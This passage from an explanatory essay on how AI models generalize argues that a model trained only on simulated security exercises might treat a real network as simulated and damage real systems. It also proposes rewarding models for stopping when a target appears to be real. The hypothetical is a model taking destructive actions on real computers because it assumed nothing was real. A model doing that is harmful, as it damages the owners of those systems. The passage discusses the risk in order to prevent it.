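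High stakes are hard to vary for a different reason. Developers can't let a model destroy real records to teach it the consequences, so they use copies. If all 10,000 of a model's security exercises took place on simulated computers, "the instructions call this an exercise" and "nothing here is real" would always be true together, and *e* would be zero. If someone then connected the next exercise to a real network by mistake, a model that relied on the instructions would treat real computers as simulated ones. Like the asthma model, it would go wrong by following a rule that was correct in every training case.

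Text fills part of this gap. A frontier model has read about accidents, lawsuits and studies that followed people for decades, so it may know that exercises can reach real systems. But the model that doubled 61 also knew the right answer, and its memory still determined what it did. Knowledge from text is more likely to guide a model's actions if some training tasks reward using it. For example, developers could include simulated systems that stand for real ones in the exercises, and reward the model for stopping when it finds signs that a target lies outside the exercise. Even a small share of such cases might be enough, as the moved coins were in CoinRun, but they would cover only the confusions that developers had thought of.
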